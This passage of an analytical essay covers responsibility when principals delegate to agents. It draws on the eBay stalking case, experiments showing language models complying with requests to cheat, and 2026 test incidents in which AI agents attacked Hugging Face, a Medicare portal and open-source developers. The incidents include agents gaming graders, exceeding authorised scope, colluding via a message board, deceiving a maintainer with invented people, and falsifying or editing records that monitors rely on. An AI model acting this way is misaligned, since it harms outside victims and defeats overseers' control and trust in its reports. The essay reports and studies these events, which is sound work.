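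This responsibility extended to the cover-up. eBay was charged with witness tampering and obstruction, even though it was in one sense a victim, since Baugh's team had lied to the company's own investigators as well as to the police. In the civil suit, Saris found too little evidence that eBay had known of Baugh's crimes to support a claim that it should have dismissed him. But she let the Steiners pursue a claim that eBay had supervised him negligently, which did not require them to show that the company knew of the crimes.

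Wenig could say he had not known, and no rule let prosecutors hold him criminally responsible for Baugh's acts merely because he was Baugh's superior. In the payoff model, eBay was nearly as likely to be blamed for an act it had not ordered as for one it had, but an executive who had not ordered the act was probably much less likely to be blamed than one who had.

This gives a firm and its executives different interests. An executive who would enjoy seeing a critic silenced, and who could disown whatever his staff did to her, might gain from leaving the method up to them, even though the shareholders would be better off if he forbade anything illegal. eBay paid about 94 percent of the settlement, counting the charitable donations. It had also paid for the attack, and the two people targeted went on publishing.

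A government's leaders can have a similar conflict with the state they serve, but a state is much harder to penalize. After Iran-Contra, Congress could hold hearings and prosecutors could charge individuals, but nobody could fine the White House or make it accept an outside monitor chosen by prosecutors, as eBay had to. eBay's criminal penalty in the Steiners' case was still fairly small. It was $3 million, the most the law allowed for the six charges, and the civil settlement cost the company about seventeen times as much.

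The executives were also only partly protected. Wenig, Wymer and Jones spent years defending a lawsuit and agreed to pay part of the settlement, although no court had found that any of them knew what Baugh was doing. Their texts caused much of the trouble. If they had said nothing about Steiner, the judge would have had far less to quote, and Baugh would have had no messages to show his team.

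## Experiments on telling a machine the goal but not the method

eBay's executives got into trouble largely because of what they had written about Ina Steiner. Someone who gives a task to a machine may be able to write much less, because some machines need only a goal and work out the method themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can instruct a machine this way. They ran 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies.

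### A die, a set of rules and a dial

Studies 1 and 2 used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported each result, and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

Study 1 had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways. One group wrote rules stating which number the machine should report for each face of the die. Another trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated, or all sixes. The last set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". These machines were simple programs, not AI agents. The dial, for example,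 set a target total between 35 and 60, and the program changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to it.

Study 2, with 801 participants, was the same except that people could choose between using the machine and reporting the rolls themselves. The two studies gave very similar results. For Study 2, the machine rows in the table include only people who chose the machine.

| Who reported the rolls | What a participant had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
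|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter a false number | about 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | Write a rule that turns a low roll into a higher report | about 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Choose examples with inflated reports | about 50% |
| A machine with a dial | Turn the dial away from "maximize accuracy" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would be less honest with the examples and the dial. They reasoned that people often pass up a dishonest gain because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, or be seen that way by others. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out a lie, such as "if the die shows one, report six", and can leave the rest to the machine. The researchers describe this as greater plausible deniability, and cite the experiments on moral wiggle room by Kuang, Dana and Weber.

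Participants were probably denying the cheating to themselves more than to anyone else. The die appeared on the screen, so the researchers could tell which reports were false, and nobody could punish a participant for cheating. The café owner does something similar if he tells himself that he only asked for his lunch customers back.

Deniability cannot explain the whole drop in honesty. The share of honest participants fell from 95 to 75 percent even when they gave the machine rules, which left them nothing to deny. The researchers had not expected this. Some people apparently cheat more readily when a machine does the reporting, even if they have to specify the lie themselves. It may also be easier to write a false rule once than to enter one false number after another.

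The 15 percent figure for the dial also depends on how the researchers counted. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so random settings would have come out as honest about 14 percent of the time. But the participants were not choosing at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, two or three times what chance would produce. The result also held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. The dial clearly increased cheating, though 15 percent may understate how many people meant to be honest.

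The rolls are fixed, so the machine can increase the profit only by reporting them falsely, and has no honest option like the café manager's flyers. A participant who turned the dial to profit was therefore closer to an owner who drops a hint with only one possible meaning than to one who gives a general instruction.

### Results that count against a preference for deniability

In Study 2, people were no more willing to use the machine when it offered more deniability. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that they would be, as one would expect if people value deniability. Of the people who could instruct the machine with rules, 53 percent used it, compared with 51 percent of those who could train it with examples and 50 percent of those who had the dial. The people who used the dial did cheat far more than those who wrote rules.

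This may be because participants had no punishment to fear. Bartling and Fischbacher's principals also delegated much less often when nobody could punish them. Study 2 is fairly good evidence that people do not seek out deniability just to feel better about 25 cents, but it is weaker evidence of how an executive who fears a lawsuit would behave.

In Study 3, 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a machine. Their instructions could have been as vague as the dial, and the video that introduced the machine drew on sample instructions that hinted at cheating. Yet only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, judging by what participants later said they had intended. This was about the same share as with explicit rules and far below the share with the dial. Independent raters put the share at 40 percent, mostly because they saw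 more requests for partial cheating.

The researchers had also predicted that people would ask machines for more cheating than they asked of other people. They found no significant difference.

The contrast between the dial and the written instructions suggests that many people will use a vague command if a designer offers one, but few will write one themselves. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that make it easy for principals to claim they did not know how the machine would interpret an instruction. A firm that gives its staff such a control may get more cheating than if it let them write their own instructions.

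In Study 3, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do a similar task themselves in future, and so did most of those who had cheated. Other experiments have found that people can delegate decisions to a machine without harming anyone. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants often let a language model decide for them when the other player could not tell, yet payoffs did not fall. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports better behaviour when people delegated, although it also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person.

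One result does point to a preference for agents who cheat without being told to. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. Principals preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

The researchers asked participants about guilt, responsibility and other feelings, but could not draw a clear conclusion from the answers. The experiments therefore show that people cheat more when the machine's controls are vaguer, but not that they do so because they want deniability.

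### What the agents did with the instructions

A principal gains nothing from an agent who refuses to cheat. In Study 3, the researchers gave the written instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The human agents earned more if their reports matched what the principal had intended, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

Both kinds of agent almost always followed requests for honesty, but they differed when the principal wanted as much cheating as possible. The table gives the Max Planck Institute's figures for how often agents cheated fully in that second case, including those from Study 4, on tax.

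| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to the moral burden that a person, unlike a machine, bears when cheating for someone else. The results held when the researchers swapped the instructions written for people and machines, so blunter instructions to machines do not explain the difference. But these figures mostly measure obedience. One of the institute's examples of a fully dishonest instruction includes "please cheat for the maximum", an order that gives the principal no deniability.

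The researchers also tested three newer models on the die-roll requests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98 percent of cases, as GPT-4 did in this test, and Llama 3.3 complied in 79 percent. The researchers then added one of three messages:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity
- a specific reminder that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is dishonest
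- an outright ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances

They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the principal's own request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received and wherever it appeared. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the request. A principal who wants the machine to cheat is unlikely to add that ban himself, but an employer could have software add it to every request its staff send.

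A firm whose standing instructions appeal to fairness and integrity could deny responsibility for cheating by truthfully saying that it had told its AI to behave well. But with three of these four models, those instructions would have done little to prevent the cheating.

Study 4 replaced the die-roll task with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, and a 35 percent tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. This time people wanted slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 percent. The difference was statistically significant, but independent raters could not detect it in the wording of the instructions.

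The full results from the tax study, which Köbis and colleagues give in a chart, show that human agents often softened a dishonest request.

| What the principal wanted | Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare nothing | Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Declare nothing | Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |
| Declare part | Human | 57% | 41% | 2% |
| Declare part | Machine | 61% | 30% | 8% |

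When the principal wanted to declare nothing, machines were as likely as people to declare the full income. Among the rest, most people compromised by declaring part of it, while the machines nearly always declared nothing. Someone who writes an angry instruction to an employee may be relying on her to tone it down, which these machines rarely did.

The last two rows show the cases closest to unrequested escalation. When the principal wanted only part of the income hidden, machines hid all of it 8 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for people. When the principal wanted an honest return, machines and people each declared nothing in about 1 percent of cases. Agents rarely went beyond the principal's wishes, and some of these cases may have come from unclear instructions.

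The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since released much more capable ones. The compliance rates are therefore a poor guide to how current AI agents behave. Newer models are not necessarily better in this respect, since GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and the easiest to restrain. The findings about what people ask for will probably stay valid longer, because they depend less on the model.

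### Whether observers blame the principal less

Nobody in these experiments could hold the principal responsible. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegating to a die protected principals less than delegating to a human agent, and a machine might protect them no better than the die did.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, reported a result that favours the machine. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten picture puzzles. Each participant, as the principal, then decided whether his own answers or an agent's would determine a third person's bonus. The agent was another participant for some, and for the others a program that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The third person could raise or lower the principal's pay by up to €4, and had to decide in advance what to do in each possible case.

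Even after a wrong answer, the average adjustment was a small reward. Principals received €0.85 when they had relied on their own wrong answer and €1.30 when the program had got it wrong, a statistically significant difference. With a human agent, the corresponding figures were €0.73 and €0.83, which did not differ reliably.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. One comparison was significant and the other was not, but that does not show that the two differ. The published averages and p-values imply that a gap this large between machine and human agents would arise by chance about one time in five. The harm was also an honest mistake from which the principal gained nothing, so observers had no reason to suspect that he had wanted it. Participants did not seem to expect lenient treatment either. Of those who could use the program, 56 percent did, compared with 46 percent of those who could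 use the human agent, and the difference is not significant.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story much closer to the café's, in which an AI hacks into bank accounts to get money. About 50 people read each version and rated how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
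|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user received 43 percent less blame when he gave the AI only the goal than when he ordered the hacking. His blame was almost exactly as low when the AI chose the goal too, so setting the goal seems to have added nothing to it.

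If we loosely treat these ratings as chances of being held responsible, we can use them in the payoff model. With p at 0.5, q is about 0.29, and the café owner's payoff from leaving the method to the agent is about −3. He would get −10 by ordering the act, but forbidding it would be better for him than either.

The ratings probably overstate how well a real principal could protect himself. Carro and Lagnado's readers knew from the story that the user had asked for something innocent, whereas the people on the café's street have only the owner's account of the request.

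Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Readers consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both had done the same thing. An employee who hacks a bank might therefore get more of the blame than an AI agent would, leaving less for her boss. That is only an inference, since none of these comparisons paired a human boss with a human employee.

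When the story also included the AI agent's developer, readers thought the developer had contributed a great deal to the harm and saw the user as less of a cause. A café owner who rents an AI agent from a software company might benefit from that, but a company that builds its own agents is both developer and user.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people can assign more responsibility to a person who works with an AI than to one who works with another human. In four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. Something then went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants. On a 100-point scale, participants gave the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the colleague was an AI. They did so even when they imagined being the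 employee themselves. The studies were not preregistered (the researchers had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analysis beforehand), and they concerned joint work, not delegation.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain their result by how independent people think an AI is. Participants saw the AI as working within limits that others had set, so they assumed that the human had exercised judgment. This fits Carro and Lagnado's results, in which readers blamed the AI most when the story said that it had chosen the hacking, and blamed the user most when the AI had only followed orders. In both sets of experiments, people tended to blame whoever they thought had made the choice. When they couldn't tell who that was, they blamed the human. A principal who says that his AI agent acted on its own may therefore need to prove it.

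People can also say that someone is more responsible without punishing him more. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (Leib, Koebis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could punish real decision-makers who had received advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice. Evaluators punished selfish decision-makers less if an AI or a person had advised them to be selfish. They considered decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a person's, but punished them no differently. These decision-makers had kept the final choice, unlike a principal who delegates, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about studies that only collect ratings, such as those by Carro and Lagnado and by Nyilasy and colleagues.

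Firms may find it especially hard to pass the blame to a machine. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people blamed service robots for mistakes less than they blamed the companies that deployed them.

Leaving the method unstated seems to reduce a principal's punishment more reliably than using a machine does. The evidence does not show that principals can count on less punishment because a machine did the harm.

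### From cheating to attacking

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls. People may not bother to protect their self-image for so little, or they may cheat more freely because so little is at stake. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect would be stronger if a principal stood to gain a fortune.

Cheating on a die roll also has no obvious victim apart from whoever funds the research. In the tax study the Red Cross lost money, and both people and machines carried out fewer of the fully dishonest requests. The die-roll and tax tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure that the victim was the reason, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that familiar ethical norms about tax made the models more cautious. Agents might be even more reluctant to damage someone's property. None of these experiments gave an AI agent the chance to attack anyone, whereas in 2026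 some agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Köbis and colleagues mention commercial cases with larger stakes, including a rental-pricing algorithm that the US Justice Department alleged had helped landlords fix prices. The Max Planck Institute thinks that probably nobody told systems like this one to cheat, and that they simply pursued vaguely defined profit goals. But the company had marketed the product as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". Like the messages about Steiner, the slogan does not name an unlawful method, but it makes it harder to claim that nobody wanted the result.

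Köbis and colleagues point out that a principal who relies on a machine may also leave more evidence than one who relies on a person. The café owner can talk to his manager in the car park, and afterwards it is his word against hers. If he types his instructions to an AI agent, an exact record of them may survive. That record will help him if he asked only for his customers back, and it may also show whether he told the agent to leave the van alone.

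## AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026

In at least three episodes in June and July 2026, AI agents attacked organisations that nobody had told them to target. All three happened during tests. OpenAI was running the agents in two, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in the third. Each time, an agent pursuing a goal ran into an obstacle and took a hostile step that its principal had not ordered.

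### Hugging Face

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and what safeguards they need, so it left out some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use.

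*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that each agent had been told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

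ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in a shared system. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

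The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags and could have submitted them for a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

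Many agents noted that this was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few refused to take part. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that had considered doing so.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation. Harvey had similarly relied on the word of his superior, Bissell, that someone higher up had approved the plots against Castro, but the agent that posted "GO" was not the first agent's superior.

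### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test of the company's models, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It looked for figures on a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent got round the restriction. It reached non-public files and apparently also wrote files to an internal server.

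OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* also quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who called the impact "relatively minor".

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", but the refusal came from the portal, not from OpenAI. These accounts describe the question that OpenAI wanted answered but mention no rule about how to answer it. If OpenAI set no such rule, this episode is the closest of the three to a case where an agent received a general instruction and took a hostile step to carry it out.

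### The British tests

AISI tests AI models for the British government. In July it asked seven models to find protected data inside a simulated computer network, and ran the test 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The attempt failed because a human reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

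AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to the technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet".

AISI also told the agents not to give up if their first approach failed and to "try different methods and tools", according to a reader who quoted the instructions in a comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). This is a milder version of Wymer's "Whatever it takes". In some runs, AISI also mistakenly gave the agents the wrong instructions, which made the task seem impossible unless they went beyond its intended scope.

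The agent may not have understood that its victims were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the test.

### How the victims found out

| Episode | When it happened | When the organisation running the agents traced it | When the victim learned who was responsible | When the public learned of it |
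|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 18 | August 11 | September 10 | September 24, from the Australian government |
| Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 20 | By July 21 | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI |
| British tests | July 25–28 | July 28 | GitHub before publication; other affected parties also contacted | By August 5, from AISI |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models four days later and admitted its part the next day.

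OpenAI took much longer to report the Medicare breach. It found the breach on August 11 while reviewing its models' past behaviour, waited 30 days, and then emailed an address that researchers normally use to report security flaws. It had still not told Australia when it published its long account of the Hugging Face attack on August 26. The Australian government had not detected the breach, so nobody outside OpenAI could blame the company for it until September 10. OpenAI may have wanted to establish what the agent had reached before telling anyone.

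AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alarm and published its account about a week later. It had less to lose by being open, because its job is to find dangerous behaviour in AI models.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Reporters and bystanders called the agents "rogue" more readily than the organisations running them did. The word appears in Schneier's title and in Scientific American's headline, *AI agents went rogue again*. Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, used it after agents took over a Modal customer's system and launched attacks from there. In remarks reproduced on Willison's blog (2026), he blamed an opening the customer had left and a "rogue agent", and said Modal's own platform had not been compromised.

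OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack describes "misaligned" behaviour and dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company said its models "took actions we did not intend" in the Medicare case. AISI called its agents' behaviour "unsanctioned" and some of its own instructions "misconfigured".

The objection to "rogue" is that it puts the blame on the machine. An employee who goes rogue turns against a firm that hired her in good faith, whereas OpenAI had trained these agents, given them an impossible task and left out safeguards. OpenAI's more careful wording has some of the same effect, because it still presents the models as the ones acting. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote instead that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which accepts that nobody at the institute wanted the attack but still identifies the institute as the attacker. California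 similarly bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

OpenAI admitted that the incident "should never have occurred". One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI also conceded that its design choices had partly enabled what its agents did.

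The argument for calling these agents "rogue" is that some of them disobeyed their instructions. The ExploitGym instructions limited them to one weakness in one program, and many wrote that Hugging Face was off limits before attacking it anyway. Others read the same message board and declined to join in, so the task did not force agents to take part. Misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the British case either, because some agents misbehaved despite having the right instructions.

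This defence is strong for the Hugging Face episode but weaker for the other two, because an agent can hardly disobey a rule it was never given. AISI had not forbidden its agents to approach outsiders, and OpenAI may not have told its research agent what to do when a website refused it access. Most people might think such rules too obvious to state, and AISI said it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed them.

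A principal also bears some responsibility for disobedience it helped to produce. OpenAI found that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. The agents searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the cybersecurity tests. The owner of ten cafés encouraged tyre-slashing in much the same way, by promoting managers with good sales figures, without ever asking them to slash tyres.

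OpenAI also controlled the conditions of the test. It later measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, which assigns responsibility according to how much each party raised the probability of the harm, suggests how much this could matter. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each agent without those protections had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an attack. If OpenAI launched 10,000 such agents and they acted independently, at least one would almost certainly attack someone. If the protections made each agent's risk a hundred times lower, the chance of any attack would be about 10 percent. OpenAI's choice of conditions would have raised the probability from about 10 percent to nearly 100,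 so almost no responsibility would be left for the agent that attacked. The real agents influenced one another, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But a principal who launches thousands of agents should expect some of them to do very unlikely things.

### Whether the developers gained or wanted it

Nobody has identified any benefit to OpenAI from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents carried it out "for no improvement on evaluation score". A higher score might have helped with advertising, but a false one would have defeated the purpose of the test. OpenAI got some aggregate statistics and file names from Medicare while testing a model.

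There is some evidence against the theory, which Pinsent Masons attributes to some commentators, that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were. OpenAI admitted its role in the first attack only after the victim had made it public, and reported the second to a general mailbox. Anthropic could not easily have staged the British incident, because AISI designed and ran the test. The theory is not absurd, though, because stories about an AI breaking into companies do advertise its abilities.

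In the payoff model, the principal's gain B was therefore close to zero. An act that brings the principal nothing is not worthwhile even if he can deny it, because he still bears some blame and suffers from the agent's misjudgements. A calculating principal would have forbidden the attack. In the model, forbidding an act prevents it, but OpenAI's instructions did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

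Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This is the best evidence against the company, and it could show wilful blindness if the people in charge had suspected a problem and chosen not to look. OpenAI's account instead describes one team that failed to pass on what it knew and another that fixed a technical fault without understanding its cause. Although this account comes from OpenAI itself, it fits the company's behaviour in early July, when it paused a number of evaluations and rebuilt the affected system before restarting them. That would be a strange thing to do if OpenAI wanted the agents to continue.

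OpenAI's conduct after the attack also suggests that it had not wanted this to happen. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training of models intended for release, and started training agents to stop when a task is impossible. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. The company said these measures had come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

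OpenAI also made its reasoning-monitoring software compulsory during any training or test in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. A firm that valued agents for overstepping would have little reason to do this, since the software alerts staff who are expected to stop the agent in serious cases. The timing weakens this evidence, because OpenAI announced the rule on August 26, after the attack on Hugging Face became public, and so had reason to tighten its monitoring whatever it privately thought of such behaviour.

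However, developers reward something close to unrequested initiative. An agent that gives up at the first refusal is not much use, so developers train agents to keep trying, and AISI also asked for persistence in its instructions. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes this led to the unauthorised messaging. A developer can want persistence and teamwork without wanting a break-in, just as the café owner can want a determined manager without wanting slashed tyres. None of the three episodes involved a paying customer, so they don't show whether customers would prefer an agent that gets round a refusal or one that stops and asks.

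People could believe that OpenAI had not intended the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare breach and still hold it responsible for both. Hugging Face seems to have believed OpenAI's claim that it had not intended the attack. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". Albanese did not accuse OpenAI of ordering the Medicare breach, but according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he conveyed his "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He also threatened legal consequences, and Australian investigators were still working on the case in late September.

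### What the records revealed

Wijk and colleagues could read what OpenAI had told its agents and what the agents had written before acting, whereas the Church Committee had to ask officials what Dulles had meant by a nod 15 years earlier. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do next. They also had most of the messages the agents had exchanged.

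These records let them trace the attack to particular agents and reconstruct why others had joined. The table covers 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, each of which could have more than one reason.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
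| Getting credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figures are rough because an AI system sorted the reasons and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely. No comparable list could exist for the CIA officers who worked on the Castro plots, because most of them wrote down as little as possible.

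In transcripts published in August, one agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but it went ahead to get a solution. Its reasoning contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models had not known they were hacking and had only been completing a task.

The records helped OpenAI show that it had not ordered the attack. Wijk and colleagues could use them to confirm that the agents' original instructions had limited the agents to something else. Without the records, OpenAI could only have asserted that it gave no such order.

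The victim of an attack, as well as the principal, holds some of the evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own side of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Those records showed what the attacker had done, but not whose agent it was or what its instructions were.

### What the records can miss

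Agents can tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues studied agents' transcripts and found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of them. The falsified entries they found were obvious tests that the agents had made in the hope of deceiving the automated grader. The investigators found little sign of agents trying to deceive humans investigating them. However, better forgeries would have been harder to spot, and between July 13 and 19 agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems, where they might have been able to change more.

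The records were also incomplete. The transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. Most of the gaps seem to have come from technical resets, which makes them less suspicious than gaps left by a person who chose which files to destroy.

The remaining transcripts were often hard to understand, because agents wrote in a compressed private shorthand and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to find and summarise the important passages, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did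 not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Even a readable chain of thought may not give the real cause of an action. If a developer punished agents for writing down bad intentions, the agents might learn to act on those intentions without writing them down. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. A less careful developer could end up with transcripts that look innocent, much as Edwards's avoidance of "bad words" left an innocent-sounding account of a murder plot.

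The most serious limit is that the developer holds the records. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, but OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove unpublished information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what they mark in the text, and that it twice invited them back to see more data. They admit that they chose some wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from allowing such investigations, but they stand by their conclusions.

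One of the marked redactions concerns how the main model had been trained and used, and the investigation did not examine how the model's behaviour arose during training. Outsiders could therefore check what OpenAI had told its agents to do, but had to rely on OpenAI's own account of what it had rewarded them for doing. When a principal is suspected of cultivating agents who overstep, the record of rewards, which corresponds to the café owner's bonuses and promotions, matters more than the record of instructions. OpenAI's admission that training had reinforced some of the bad behaviour is credible because it was embarrassing, but a firm with something worse to hide could have said nothing.

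The Medicare breach shows how much public knowledge of these incidents depends on developers being willing to look for them and report them. The Australian government had not noticed the breach, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review its models' activity. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. State hackers who use AI agents would have strong reasons to refuse such scrutiny.

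## States, proxies and AI agents: from Nicaragua v. United States to AI-run hacking

A government that sends an AI agent against another country is unlikely to publish the agent's transcripts, so the victim has to work out who is responsible without them. International law has rules for attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act and which state is legally responsible for it. Courts developed these rules for soldiers, rebels and mobs. The best-known precedent concerns American support for the Contras.

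Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 before the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. The United States refused to take part in the final stage, and the Court ruled in June 1986.

### The attacks that the CIA ordered

In 1983 and 1984, raiders paid by the CIA mined Nicaraguan ports, twice blew up an oil pipeline at Puerto Sandino and destroyed five fuel tanks at Corinto. The men came from other Latin American countries, and the CIA called them "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets". It also provided a ship, speedboats and guns, and Americans helped plan and direct the raids. The International Court of Justice attributed the raids to the United States, although it had no proof that any American soldier had taken part directly.

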